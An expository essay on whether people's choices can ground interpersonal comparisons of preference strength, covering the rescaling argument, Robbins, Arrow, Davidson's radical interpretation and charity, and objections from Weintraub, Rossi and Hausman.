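# Can people's choices show whose preference is stronger?

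## What do a person's choices fix about the strength of their preferences?

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a claim that relates one person's utility to another's, where utility is a number that represents how much somebody wants something. The disputed comparisons are mostly about whether one person prefers A to B more strongly than another prefers B to A. People make such comparisons daily, but economists and philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether anything in people's behaviour supports them.

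Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children, Adam and Eve, have to share one can of soup. Adam prefers clam chowder and Eve prefers tomato. Both accept that Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is only moderately fond of tomato soup and doesn't mind chowder. They agree on the chowder because they think Adam's preference is stronger. Seeing each child reach for a can would not be enough to show whose preference was stronger, because the two choices would differ only in which soup each child picked. Rossi cautions that the children's agreement shows that they believe their preferences are comparable, but they could believe this even if there were no fact about whose preference is stronger.

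Someone could be very good at predicting which soup Adam will pick tomorrow and still have no basis for judging whether he wants his soup more than Eve wants hers. Choosing one can for both of them is a third task, separate from the other two.

Preference learning means working backwards from a person's observed choices to a utility function, which assigns numbers to options to represent that person's preferences. An analyst records what somebody picks from various menus and looks for numbers that make the picked option the highest on each menu. Economists do this with consumers' purchases. AI developers do it with raters, who compare pairs of outputs from an AI system. The developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Real people waver between options, so statistical models of choice add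 a random element. But the difficulty of inferring strength from choices arises even for people who never waver, so it is simpler to start with them.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose Carla and Dev want to spend Saturday morning together, and they can run, walk or stay home. Carla likes running best, then walking, then staying home. Dev likes walking best, then running, then staying home.

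An analyst who sees only plain choices between options can learn at most how the person ranks them. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Kenneth Arrow (1950) put two conditions on a rational chooser. The first is that, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second is that the person's preferences are transitive, so somebody who prefers running to walking and walking to staying home also prefers running to staying home. Arrow pointed out that when both conditions hold, an analyst who knows what a person would choose from every pair can work out what that person would choose from any larger menu, and so needs only the ranking to predict the person's choices.

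A person's ranking of options does not fix the strength of their preferences. The philosopher Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sets out a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. With a finite or countable set of options, a person's preferences satisfy Arrow's two conditions exactly when some utility function represents them, and any strictly increasing transformation of that function represents them equally well. Utility in this sense is called ordinal. Carla's ranking fits the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 for running, walking and staying home. Squaring them gives 1, 0.25 and 0, which fit just as well. On the original numbers, the step from home to walking is as large as the step from walking to running, but after squaring it is a third as large. So plain choices between options don't settle how Carla's own preferences compare in strength with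 one another, let alone with Dev's.

Choices between gambles narrow down the utilities we can assign to a person's options. Suppose Carla can choose between a certain walk and a lottery that gives her a run with probability *p* and a morning at home otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the walk when *p* is close to 0, and she is indifferent at some point in between, say *p* = 0.5. If running has utility 1 for her and staying home has utility 0, and if a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, then walking has utility 0.5. Dev is indifferent between a certain run and a lottery with a 30% chance of a walk and a 70% chance of staying home. If walking has utility 1 for him and staying home has utility 0, then running has utility 0.3.

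In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which this procedure is legitimate. List gives their theorem in a standard form. The person must rank lotteries as well as plain options, completely and transitively. No option may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (the Archimedean condition). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two the person prefers (independence). Given these conditions, the person's preferences can be represented by a cardinal utility function, on which the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so replacing *u* with *a* + *bu*, where *b* is positive, gives a function that fits the person's choices equally well.

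What survives such a replacement is any ratio of one person's utility differences:

$$\frac{(a+bu(x))-(a+bu(y))}{(a+bu(z))-(a+bu(w))}=\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{u(z)-u(w)}$$

Subtraction cancels the *a*, and division cancels the *b*. Temperature works the same way. Readings of 0, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 32, 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit, and on each scale the two gaps are equal, although the zero and the size of a degree differ. Carla's choices between gambles thus show that her step from home to walking equals her step from walking to running, but they don't fix the zero or the unit.

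These ratios may not be ratios of preference strength. The lotteries directly measure which risks Carla will take, and somebody who dislikes uncertainty for its own sake may turn down a gamble for reasons that have little to do with how much she wants each prize. Treating Carla's utility differences as strengths therefore assumes that her attitude to risk doesn't distort them. That assumption is open to challenge, but the problem of comparing two people remains even if everybody grants it.

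### Carla and Dev

Suppose Carla and Dev agree to do whatever has the larger total utility.

| | Run | Walk | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dev | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Carla, tripled | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total with Carla tripled | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

On the original numbers, they walk, because walking totals 1.5 and running totals 1.3. If we multiply all of Carla's numbers by three, they run, by 3.3 to 2.5. But Carla would still make the same choices, including between gambles. She still ranks running over walking over staying home. An even chance of running or staying home is now worth 1.5 to her, and so is a certain walk, so she is still indifferent between them. An analyst with a complete record of what Carla and Dev would each choose has no more reason to use the original numbers than the tripled ones.

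If Carla's numbers are multiplied by *k*, running instead of walking gains her 0.5*k* and costs Dev 0.7, so running wins whenever *k* is above 1.4. The decision therefore depends on the unit used for Carla's numbers, which neither person's choices determine. Adding a constant to her numbers doesn't change the decision. If Carla gets an extra 10 points for every option, the totals become 11.3 for running and 11.5 for walking, so they still walk.

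The original numbers ran from 0 to 1 for both Carla and Dev. Using the same scale for both assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for each of them, which their choices don't show. Rossi gives the example of two people who both assign 0.5 to an option on a 0-to-1 scale. The evidence is consistent with one of them preferring their top option ten times as intensely as the other prefers theirs.

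The 0-to-1 rule can also give a different answer when an option is added. Say the pair can also swim in cold water, which Carla ranks equal to staying home. Dev dislikes the swim so much that staying home falls exactly halfway between it and a walk. Rescaled from 0 to 1, Dev's numbers become 0 for swimming, 0.5 for staying home, 0.65 for running and 1 for walking, while Carla's stay the same. Running now totals 1.65 and walking 1.5, so under the rule the pair should run instead of walk, because of a swim that neither would choose. List reports that Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, nevertheless thinks the rule is warranted if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, though Hausman denies that utilitarians ought to care about utility in this sense.

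Carla and Dev's problem is about differences in utility, meaning how much each would gain or lose by a switch. Other comparisons are about levels, such as whether Carla at home is worse off than Dev on a run. Adding 10 to all of Carla's utilities may change how her level compares with Dev's, but it doesn't change how their gains and losses compare. We need to compare levels to apply a rule that favours whoever is worst off, and differences to apply one that adds up gains and losses. List classifies assumptions about utility by the transformations they permit, and he counts a comparison as meaningful only if its result is the same under all of those transformations.

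| What is available | Permitted change to person *i*'s utilities | Are levels comparable across people? | Are differences comparable across people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparability | any strictly increasing transformation, separately for each person | no | no |
| Cardinal utility, no comparability | *aᵢ* + *bᵢuᵢ* | no | no |
| Cardinal utility, comparable units | *aᵢ* + *buᵢ*, with the same *b* for everyone | no | yes |

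Plain choices support only the top row, and choices between gambles support the middle one. The middle row differs from the bottom row only in the subscript on *b*, which lets the unit of utility vary from person to person. Removing the subscript requires a common unit, so that one point of utility means the same strength of preference in Carla as in Dev.

### Robbins and Arrow

The economist Lionel Robbins gave scepticism about comparisons between people its best-known form in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was attacking an argument for redistribution. Its supporters reasoned that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a rich man values his last pound less than a poor man values his, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins accepted diminishing marginal utility as a principle about how one person ranks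 the uses of goods, but he objected to extending it to comparisons between different people.

Robbins supported the objection with a test. Suppose two observers disagree about whether A prefers *n* to *m* at certain prices. They can ask A, or watch what A chooses at those prices. Now suppose they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. If they ask, A and B may each claim to get more, and blood samples would not measure satisfaction. Robbins concluded that ranking A's preference above B's in importance is "essentially normative". He accepted that people in Western democracies assume equal capacities for satisfaction when they design taxes, and he thought the assumption convenient. But if a visitor insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, nobody could prove him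 wrong.

Robbins said people could defend redistribution by appealing to convenience or to ultimate values. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

The visitor's claim is the rescaling argument with ten in place of three. That argument shows only that a person's choices don't fix the unit for measuring their preferences. Robbins also held that testimony, physiology and introspection don't fix it, but he gave examples rather than a proof. So someone could accept everything about Carla and Dev's numbers and still think that Robbins gave up on the other evidence too early.

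In his 1950 paper, Arrow similarly assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", so that a ranking describes a person's tastes completely. He then proved his impossibility theorem, which states that no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a single collective ranking satisfies a few mild-looking conditions, including that the method respect unanimous preferences and that no individual be a dictator. As List explains, replacing the rankings with cardinal utilities doesn't avoid this result if each person's unit is chosen independently. When the utilities share a common unit, some methods satisfy all the conditions. In a survey of the field, Blackorby and Bossert call richer information about well-being the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

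Arrow himself seems to have regretted the lack of a measure of utility that could be added up. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* quotes a 1987 interview in which he described himself as "a kind of utilitarian manqué", who would happily add up utilities if he knew what to add.

### Wanting and benefiting

Robbins's test starts with what A prefers and ends with how much satisfaction A and B get from their incomes. Arthur Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, warned against treating preference and satisfaction as the same thing. The satisfaction people get from fulfilling a desire isn't always in proportion to the desire's intensity, since they may be mistaken about what they will enjoy. Pigou also cited Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who said he did not judge his pleasures greater or smaller in exact proportion to how strongly they influenced his will.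 Some economists had used "utility" for both desire and satisfaction. Pigou kept the word for satisfaction, whereas Rossi uses it for the intensity of preference, which is the sense that matters for Carla and Dev.

Even if somebody established that Carla wants to run more than Dev wants to walk, it wouldn't follow that running does her more good, since she may have forgotten about her knee. It also wouldn't follow that the pair ought to run, since Dev might have given way on the last four Saturdays. Evidence about enjoyment isn't automatically evidence about strength of preference either. List discusses utility as an experienced form of welfare, so some of his conclusions need further argument before they apply to preference strength. His conclusion about rescaling applies directly, because it depends only on which transformations leave the evidence unaffected.

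### Underdetermined or indeterminate

Carla and Dev's choices don't settle which of them has the stronger preference. The choices may merely underdetermine the answer, or the question may also be indeterminate, and List's paper is useful mainly for distinguishing these possibilities. Evidence underdetermines a claim when the claim is consistent with the evidence but doesn't follow from it, which is purely a matter of logic. A question is indeterminate when the evidence underdetermines every candidate answer and no independent fact makes one of them correct. Saying that a question is indeterminate is a much stronger claim because it also concerns what facts there are.

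What it means to triple Carla's numbers depends on whether there is a fact about how strongly she prefers running. Nebel recalls the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a real change, such as everyone becoming twice as well off, is different from a change in the units used to record it. If there is such a fact, then "Carla cares three times as much as we thought" is a substantive hypothesis, perhaps a true one, which her choices happen not to test. If there is no such fact, the tripled numbers are only another way of recording the same preferences. The rescaling argument can't decide between these readings. It shows that her choices underdetermine the numbers, and anyone who concludes from this that there is no fact about strength has added a premise.

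List draws a parallel with W. V. Quine's work on translation. Quine imagined a linguist who notices that speakers of an unknown language assent to "Gavagai!" in just the circumstances in which the linguist would assent to "Rabbit!". The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would also fit the evidence if the linguist adjusted the translation of other sentences to match. Quine held that even a complete record of the speakers' linguistic behaviour would be compatible with rival translations, and that no hidden fact determines which is right, so translation is indeterminate. He thought that evidence also underdetermines theory in physics, but he did not conclude that physical theories are indeterminate.

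For utility, the counterpart of the odd translation is a hypothesis that List takes from William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern utility theory. Jevons suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. He thought nobody could ever discover the difference if it were the same in every direction: "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind".

The parallel is imperfect in an important way. Quine, as List notes, took the radical view that speakers lack privileged access even to their own meanings, but on the usual view of utility, Carla does have access to her own utility. If she can feel how much she wants to run, that is some reason to think there is a fact about how much she wants to, and so to call the comparison with Dev underdetermined rather than indeterminate. The reason isn't conclusive, because she can't feel how much Dev wants to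 walk, and one can doubt that the strengths of two feelings must stand in a definite ratio, even if each feeling is vivid to the person who has it.

List concludes that even indeterminacy would not make comparison impossible. Translators settle on one workable scheme out of many, guided by convention and simplicity, and within that scheme questions of meaning have answers. Similarly, people could stipulate that the step from severe deprivation to having plenty counts equally for everyone. Together with each person's choices between gambles, this stipulation would fix a common unit. It would also be a decision about how to count people, which Carla and Dev's choices do not support. Donald Davidson, another philosopher who wrote on both translation and preference, argued that nobody can work out what Carla prefers without already having compared her with somebody.

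## Why did Davidson think that interpreting people involves comparing their preferences?

Davidson made this argument in a 1986 essay, "Judging Interpersonal Interests", and a slightly altered version appears in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He thought it remarkable that people seldom find it hard to compare the interests of others. He said this is, on the whole, no harder than weighing conflicting interests of one's own. But he thought nobody had satisfactorily explained the basis for these comparisons.

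Jeffrey's case of Adam, Eve and the can of soup is an example of the everyday judgement Davidson wanted to support. Rossi points out that comparing their preferences helps the children decide which can to open and also helps explain why they react so differently to the soups. Davidson preferred cases in which the judge isn't comparing her own interests with anybody else's, so we can suppose that a parent is choosing the can.

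Davidson's own example is a woman who must sell her house to one of two buyers, B and C. Suppose she says she is selling to B because B wants the house more. Her evidence is that B is willing to pay more, although the two have similar incomes and responsibilities. It is hard to tell whether she has discovered something about the buyers or simply decided to count willingness to pay in B's favour. This casts doubt on what seems the natural view, that she works out what each buyer wants, compares the strengths of their desires, and then decides.

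To avoid this, Davidson looked for what he called a "basis" for comparison, one that the judge would not choose with her decision in mind. That ruled out stipulating a common scale on the grounds that it seemed fair, as the philosopher Frederic Schick had done with a version of the 0-to-1 rule. Jeffrey also regarded comparisons as normative from the start. Davidson thought Jeffrey's proposal was basically right but said Jeffrey had given no reason to think it was.

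Davidson accepted the rescaling argument. He discussed two workers, one of whom will do the same job for lower wages because he is physically stronger and minds the work less. If we multiply all of one worker's utilities by three, we predict the same choices at the same wages and explain them equally well. So Davidson could not defend comparisons by saying they improve our explanations of what people do. He argued instead that we already make comparisons when we work out what somebody's preferences are.

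### Radical interpretation

A single choice fits many combinations of belief and desire. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to see into the next valley. The easier mountain, K1, may or may not have a view of it, and the harder one, K2, certainly does. Her utility is 1 for the easy climb with a view, 0 for the easy climb without a view, and *m* for the hard climb. If she thinks the probability of a view from K1 is *p*, climbing K1 has an expected utility of *p*, so she prefers K1 whenever *p* is greater than *m*. When we see her set off up K1, we learn only that *p* is greater than *m*. She may be confident of the view and fairly happy to climb K2, with *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.8, or she may doubt that there is a view and dread K2, with *p* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.2.

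The philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to separate a person's degrees of belief from their utilities by observing a suitable series of choices. But to use his method, an observer must already know what the options mean to the person choosing. Somebody walking up a mountain, for example, might want a view or might be doing penance. We could ask, but we would have to understand the answer, and Davidson thought we couldn't work out what people's words mean without also working out what they believe and want.

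He therefore asked how an interpreter could work out all three together from a person's behaviour and circumstances alone, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter first observes that the speaker would rather have one sentence be true than another, without understanding either, and then looks for the speaker's logical words. Davidson described a pattern of preferences that would identify an expression meaning "not both", from which one can define "not", "and" and the other connectives of elementary logic. The interpreter can then recognise the negation of a sentence and a tautology, which is true whatever happens.

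With these in hand, the interpreter can infer degrees of belief, using a version of decision theory that Jeffrey devised. In Jeffrey's theory, learning that a tautology is true is worth nothing, because it isn't news. If we set its desirability at 0, any sentence *S* with probability *p* satisfies

$$p\,d(S)+(1-p)\,d(\text{not-}S)=0$$

where *d* is how desirable it would be for the sentence to be true. In Davidson's example, a person wants it to be true that no nuclear war breaks out tomorrow, and wants just as much to find a quarter in the street. Suppose the two sentences both have desirability 1, and that the person gives the first a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. Then the falsity of the first has desirability −99, while the falsity of the second has desirability of about −0.01. The interpreter reasons backwards. If the speaker likes the two truths equally but dreads one falsehood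 far more, the speaker must think that sentence more likely to be true.

The interpreter still has to connect the sentences with the world. If rain causes the speaker to give a sentence a high probability, and the speaker gives it a low one in dry weather, the interpreter guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. The guess gains support if the speaker is less sure of the sentence when the rain is hard to see, or treats a patter on the roof as evidence for it. As the interpreter assigns meanings to more sentences, they may need to revise earlier guesses. Once the meanings are settled, the interpreter also knows what the speaker believes and wants, because the speaker's beliefs and desires were already attached to those sentences.

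Davidson described this procedure to show that interpretation is possible in principle and to identify what an interpreter has to assume. He didn't think anybody learns a language this way.

### The principle of charity

The interpreter has to assume the principle of charity, that other people are largely rational and share many of the interpreter's own beliefs and values. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer divides the principle into two demands, using names that Davidson gave them elsewhere. Coherence concerns how a person's attitudes fit with one another, and correspondence concerns how they fit the person's surroundings.

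The interpreter relies on coherence to identify a speaker's logical words and degrees of belief. Somebody who accepted sentences and their negations at random could not be interpreted. Lillehammer explains that coherence is both logical and practical. If Andy thinks that Harry is a bachelor, he must also think that Harry is an unmarried man. If Sheila proposes to Harry, we can make sense of this only by supposing that she wants to marry him, or wants something else that she thinks a proposal will get her. People can be inconsistent in places, but the less coherent they are, the less definite their thoughts are.

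Coherence isn't enough to identify what a speaker believes and wants, because many bizarre sets of beliefs and desires are coherent and fit the same behaviour. The interpreter excludes most of these by assuming that the speaker responds to much the same features of the world as the interpreter does. This assumption, called correspondence, is why the interpreter takes a sentence prompted by rain to be about rain.

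Rossi takes two formulations of correspondence from Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig's book on Davidson. The first is that the interpreter and the speaker believe the same things, other things being equal. The second is that the beliefs that the speaker's surroundings prompt, and that are about those surroundings, are true, other things being equal. The formulations differ because two people could agree and both be wrong. But an interpreter can check a speaker's beliefs only against her own view of the world, so in practice she will count as true what she believes.

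Davidson extended the demands for coherence and agreement from beliefs to values, because people believe and desire the truth of the same sentences. If an interpreter decides that a sentence means that it is raining, she has settled what the speaker believes when he accepts it and what he desires when he wants it to be true. An interpretation can therefore fail because it gives him absurd desires, even if his beliefs look reasonable. We already look for coherence in desires. If somebody seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, we tend to suspect that they changed their mind or that we misunderstood the options. Davidson thought there was also pressure towards agreement, because we presume that what causes us to want something will cause others to want it too, though other evidence often overrides this presumption.

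Suppose the parent has to interpret Adam without knowing his language. Adam tastes the tomato soup, grimaces and pushes the bowl away. The parent supposes that he finds it disgusting. He would also push the bowl away if he loved the taste and wanted above all to deprive himself of things he loves, but she has no reason to attribute such a strange desire to him unless something else about him supports it. She doesn't have to share Adam's tastes to understand him, but she has to recognise disgust as a reason for refusing food.

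### From interpretation to comparison

The philosopher Robert Williams defends a more recent theory of how behaviour and evidence fix a person's desires. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, he traces the rescaling problem to a lack of coordination. If we find utilities that make sense of Ann's choices, and then do the same for Bob, nothing requires the two interpretations to fit together. He concludes that a theory on which desires are comparable needs a further constraint.

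Davidson's principle of charity looks like such a constraint. His interpreter has to describe what Ann and Bob want using her own concepts, and she identifies the objects of their desires by the part those objects play in her own thoughts and feelings. She is relating each of them to herself, so their preferences are never on completely separate scales.

Davidson said that the comparison is "implied in the attribution" of a desire, but he did not mean that an interpreter makes a comparison, consciously or unconsciously, whenever she attributes one. He was more careful when discussing beliefs. He said that attributing them establishes a basis for comparative judgements but is not itself such a judgement, and he thought that much the same was true of values. He is probably best understood as claiming that anyone who can interpret two people already has what she needs to compare them.

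We can set out the argument as follows, with Davidson's own words in quotation marks.

1. Davidson: making other people's attitudes intelligible "necessarily involves our fitting others into our own scheme to a degree".
2. Davidson: this applies to values as well as beliefs, because interpreters must presume that "similar causes beget similar evaluations in interpreter and interpreted".
3. Davidson: a person who attributes preferences to somebody else "necessarily uses his own values in a way that provides a basis for comparison".
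4. Reconstruction: this basis relates the two people's preferences in strength, as well as in what they are preferences for.
5. Reconstruction: a judge who has related both B's and C's preferences to her own in strength can compare B's with C's.
6. Davidson: the best interpretation is "as objectively correct as can be", even though it relies on the interpreter's own standards.
7. Reconstruction: judgements about whether B's preference is stronger than C's can therefore be objectively correct.

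An example makes premise 5 clearer, though Davidson gave no procedure of this kind. Suppose the parent decides that Adam prefers chowder to tomato about as strongly as she prefers coffee to cold tea, and that Eve prefers tomato to chowder about as strongly as the parent prefers a blue pen to a black one. The parent's choices between gambles might show that her preference for coffee over cold tea is five times as strong as her preference for the blue pen over the black one. She should then conclude that Adam's preference is five times as strong as Eve's. The ratio between two of her own utility differences is meaningful without a common unit, but she can use it to compare the children only because she has already matched each child's preference with one of hers.

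Premise 4 is supposed to guarantee that such matches are available. Davidson concludes that we can judge "the relative strengths of our own interests and those of others", but most of his argument is about how interpreters work out what people want and whether their wants are consistent. As Rossi sets out the argument, an interpreter projects three things onto another person: the role that mental states play, their content, and the standards of rationality that they obey. Assuming that preferences play the same role in Adam as in the parent means assuming that his preferences have strengths, but it may not tell her how those strengths compare with hers.

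The chowder case makes premise 4 look more obvious than it is. If the parent knows that Adam finds tomatoes repulsive and that Eve is only moderately fond of them, she has already judged how strongly each child feels, very likely by relying on what those feelings are like for her. Davidson can say that she needs no further principle to compare the children. But if she knew only how each child ranks the soups and which gambles each would take, she could predict their choices without using words like "repulsive". According to Gandjour's *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Ruth Weintraub objects that interpretation requires only that we put everybody on the same utility scale, which doesn't make the strengths of their preferences comparable.

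Premise 6 answers a worry about bias. If the parent has to use her own values to interpret Adam, she may seem to be distorting what he really wants. Davidson replied that this worry would make sense only if we had some other idea of what desires are really like, against which we could check her interpretation. He thought we have no such idea, and that the assumptions needed to understand people are part of what it is for them to have beliefs and desires at all. The argument is transcendental because it concludes that something must hold on the grounds that interpretation would be impossible without it. Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks it is vulnerable to Barry Stroud's objection to strong arguments of this kind, which is roughly that what we must believe may still be false.

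### How much agreement the argument needs

Davidson did not claim to have a method for deciding hard cases. He also distinguished comparing preferences from deciding whose preference should win. He said that fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role in working out what people want. The parent could judge that Adam's preference is stronger and still open the tomato soup because Adam chose yesterday.

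He also denied that his argument was about sympathy. People can choose whether to view somebody's motives generously, but only after they have largely understood what that person believes and wants. He was also not asking what we would prefer in somebody else's place. He found the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" unintelligible, because it might mean either what I prefer now or what you prefer now.

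The argument doesn't require people to agree on all values either. Davidson thought we need enough agreement to make sense of our differences, and that disagreements about particular acts are usually easier to understand than disagreements about general principles. In a later essay, "The Objectivity of Values", he said that comparability doesn't by itself imply agreed standards. But he also made the stronger claim that people who understood each other and had all the non-evaluative facts right would agree on their basic values.

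Lillehammer grants Davidson's account of interpretation but thinks it supports agreement only on comparatively basic values, those most central to making sense of people as acting for reasons. The best candidates are norms of consistency. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but this gives us little reason to think they could resolve their disagreements about it.

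Davidson might reply that if people who disagree are using the same concept, shared criteria will show who is right once everybody knows the facts. Lillehammer points out that the criteria may be evaluative too. People might agree that it is right to pay somebody a compliment if it will do him good, and still disagree about what counts as doing him good. There may also be several reasonable ways to extend a concept to new cases, and competent speakers may dispute the criteria themselves. So people could understand each other, know the same facts and still disagree about what is just.

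Lillehammer also argues that charity doesn't require everybody to value any particular things. He considers the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of somebody who wants a saucer of mud. The desire seems unintelligible on its own, but he thinks Davidson's theory could allow it if the person's other attitudes were coherent and mostly responded to the world in familiar ways. An interpreter can accept almost any single odd desire if there is enough agreement elsewhere.

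Lillehammer is writing about whether values are objective, but his point also limits how far charity can help us compare the strength of people's preferences. Charity guarantees that any two people who understand each other share some values, but different pairs may share different ones. So it doesn't guarantee that there is something everybody wants, such as relief from hunger, that we could use as a common unit. Even if everybody did want relief from hunger, we would need a further reason to think that they all wanted it equally strongly, which a common unit would require.

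## Does interpretation require comparable strengths, or only a shared scale?

Davidson's argument depends on premise 4, that an interpreter who works out what two people want has also compared how strong their preferences are. Ruth Weintraub denied this in a 1998 article, "Do Utility Comparisons Pose a Problem?". As Gandjour quotes her, to interpret people we need only assume that "agents' utilities straddle the same interval". For instance, an interpreter might put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and still not know whether 0.5 stands for as strong a preference in one person as in another.

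### Two people on the same interval

Suppose the parent can also offer bread for lunch, and has learned all she can from Adam's and Eve's choices. Adam likes chowder best and tomato soup least, and Eve has the opposite ranking. Each is indifferent between bread and a 50% chance of each soup.

| | Chowder | Bread | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Eve, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
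| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, if he cares ten times as much | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total with Eve unchanged | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |

The three lunches tie on the 0-to-1 numbers. Chowder is far ahead if Adam cares ten times as much as Eve, and tomato soup is far ahead if the reverse is true. The parent would predict the same choices in all three cases, including choices between gambles. Her numbers for each child measure a lunch only against that child's own best and worst.

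Weintraub's objection depends on what "the same interval" means. It may be only a way of writing utilities down, as when two schools with different exams both report marks as percentages. In that case, using the same interval implies nothing about whose preference is stronger. But it may also mean that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. That would be a comparison of strength, and if interpreters had to assume it, Davidson would be right that interpretation requires such comparisons.

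The first reading seems right. If the parent put Adam on a scale from 0 to 10 and left Eve on one from 0 to 1, she would understand each of them as well as before. To rely on the second reading, Davidson would have to show that interpreters can't decline it the way people can decline Schick's rule.

### What it takes to explain an action

Rossi accepts that an interpreter has to assume that other people's attitudes resemble her own in role, content and structure, where structure means their consistency with one another. This assumption already lets her make some comparisons, such as noticing that Adam wants something she would never want, or that his preferences are circular while hers aren't. But Rossi argues that the interpreter can explain what Adam does without the further assumption that the strengths of his preferences and hers lie on a single scale.

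Say Adam walks to the shop in the rain to buy chowder. The parent explains this by supposing that he wants chowder more than he wants to stay dry. Eve doesn't go out for tomato soup, and the parent supposes that she wants to stay dry more than she wants the soup. Adam may want chowder more than Eve wants tomato soup, or Eve may just hate the rain more than he does. Both explanations work in either case, because each compares one person's desires with each other, not with the other person's.

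Rossi argues that the strength of a preference is a causal property, since it helps to produce behaviour, but its comparability with someone else's preference is not. If two theories assign the same relative strengths to each child's preferences and differ only on how the children compare, they posit the same causes and explain the same behaviour equally well. He adds a neutral theory, which records that two people both assign 0.5 to something but leaves open whether they want it equally. It explains their behaviour just as well. If that is right, interpretation doesn't require comparable strengths.

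I don't think this shows that there is no fact about whose preference is stronger, since there may be such a fact even if it causes nothing. If Adam bangs his head on a beam that Eve walks under, the cause is his height and not the fact that he is taller than Eve, but their heights can still be compared. Preferences, however, have nothing like the beam that both children walk under. Tripling Adam's height would change our predictions about who hits the beam. Tripling the strength of his desire for chowder would also change our predictions if his dislike of rain stayed the same, but if we triple both, he still goes to the shop.

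Davidson could not easily reject this reasoning, since he had used it himself. He used his case of the two workers against the economist John Harsanyi, who held that comparisons between people are factual claims supported by ordinary evidence. Davidson would have to say that his own comparison is part of understanding people at all, whereas Harsanyi's is an extra hypothesis about people we already understand. Rossi's neutral interpreter is a counterexample to this reply, unless Davidson can point to something the interpreter fails to understand.

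The parent can understand behaviour that responds to other people's preferences without comparing those preferences herself. When Eve agrees to chowder because Adam wants it more, a comparison seems to be among the causes of what she does. But she acts on her belief that he wants it more, and she would agree even if the belief were false. To explain her behaviour, the parent needs to attribute the belief to Eve but doesn't need to share it.

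### Hausman's defence of the zero–one rule

Somebody could accept all this and still think that a shared scale is the only kind of comparison we should want. The zero–one rule, which gave Carla and Dev their original numbers, can be written as a formula:

$$u^*(x)=\frac{u(x)-u(\text{worst})}{u(\text{best})-u(\text{worst})}$$

This is a ratio of one person's utility differences, so rescaling that person's utilities doesn't change it. The rule therefore produces definite numbers from each person's choices, and the only question is what we learn by comparing one person's numbers with another's.

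Most defenders of the rule have appealed to fairness. Hausman argued in "The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons" (*Mind*, 1995) that the rule doesn't need that support. He was discussing the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, where a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whatever they feel about it. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which a language model wrote and Hausman reportedly called accurate, he took literally the economists' claim that utility only represents preference. On that understanding, a utility number marks a place in a person's ranking, not an amount of anything the person has.

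Suppose we want to know whether Ira's preferences are better satisfied than Jill's. If we have only their rankings, we can tell whether each person's situation is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. We can't compare positions in between by counting the alternatives below each one, because there is no uniquely correct way to divide up alternatives, and there are infinitely many once we include lotteries. A cardinal scale adds distances between alternatives, but these don't help if the scale is unbounded, because the distance above and below every alternative is then infinite for both people. Hausman concluded that we can compare Ira with Jill only if each has a scale with a top and a bottom.

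Hausman then argued that the bottoms of Ira's and Jill's preference rankings must count as equal, and so must the tops. If both people are at the bottom, neither has any preference satisfied. Anyone who says that Jill's bottom is lower must be thinking of some good other than preference satisfaction. He also imagined that Jill's preferences change until they are identical to Ira's, while she stays at the bottom of her ranking. If her old bottom was lower than Ira's, she must now be better off, because her preferences now match his and are equally unsatisfied. But her preferences were wholly unsatisfied both before and after the change, so on the view under discussion her well-being hasn't changed. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to say that the bottoms were equal all along.

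This clever argument concerns how well people's preferences are satisfied, whereas Davidson's premise concerns how strong they are. Ira and Jill may both get exactly what they most want, even though Jill longed for it and Ira was only mildly in favour. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, argues that the two can differ even within one person. He rejects the standard view that the degree to which a preference is satisfied is the degree to which the person prefers what happened to the alternatives.

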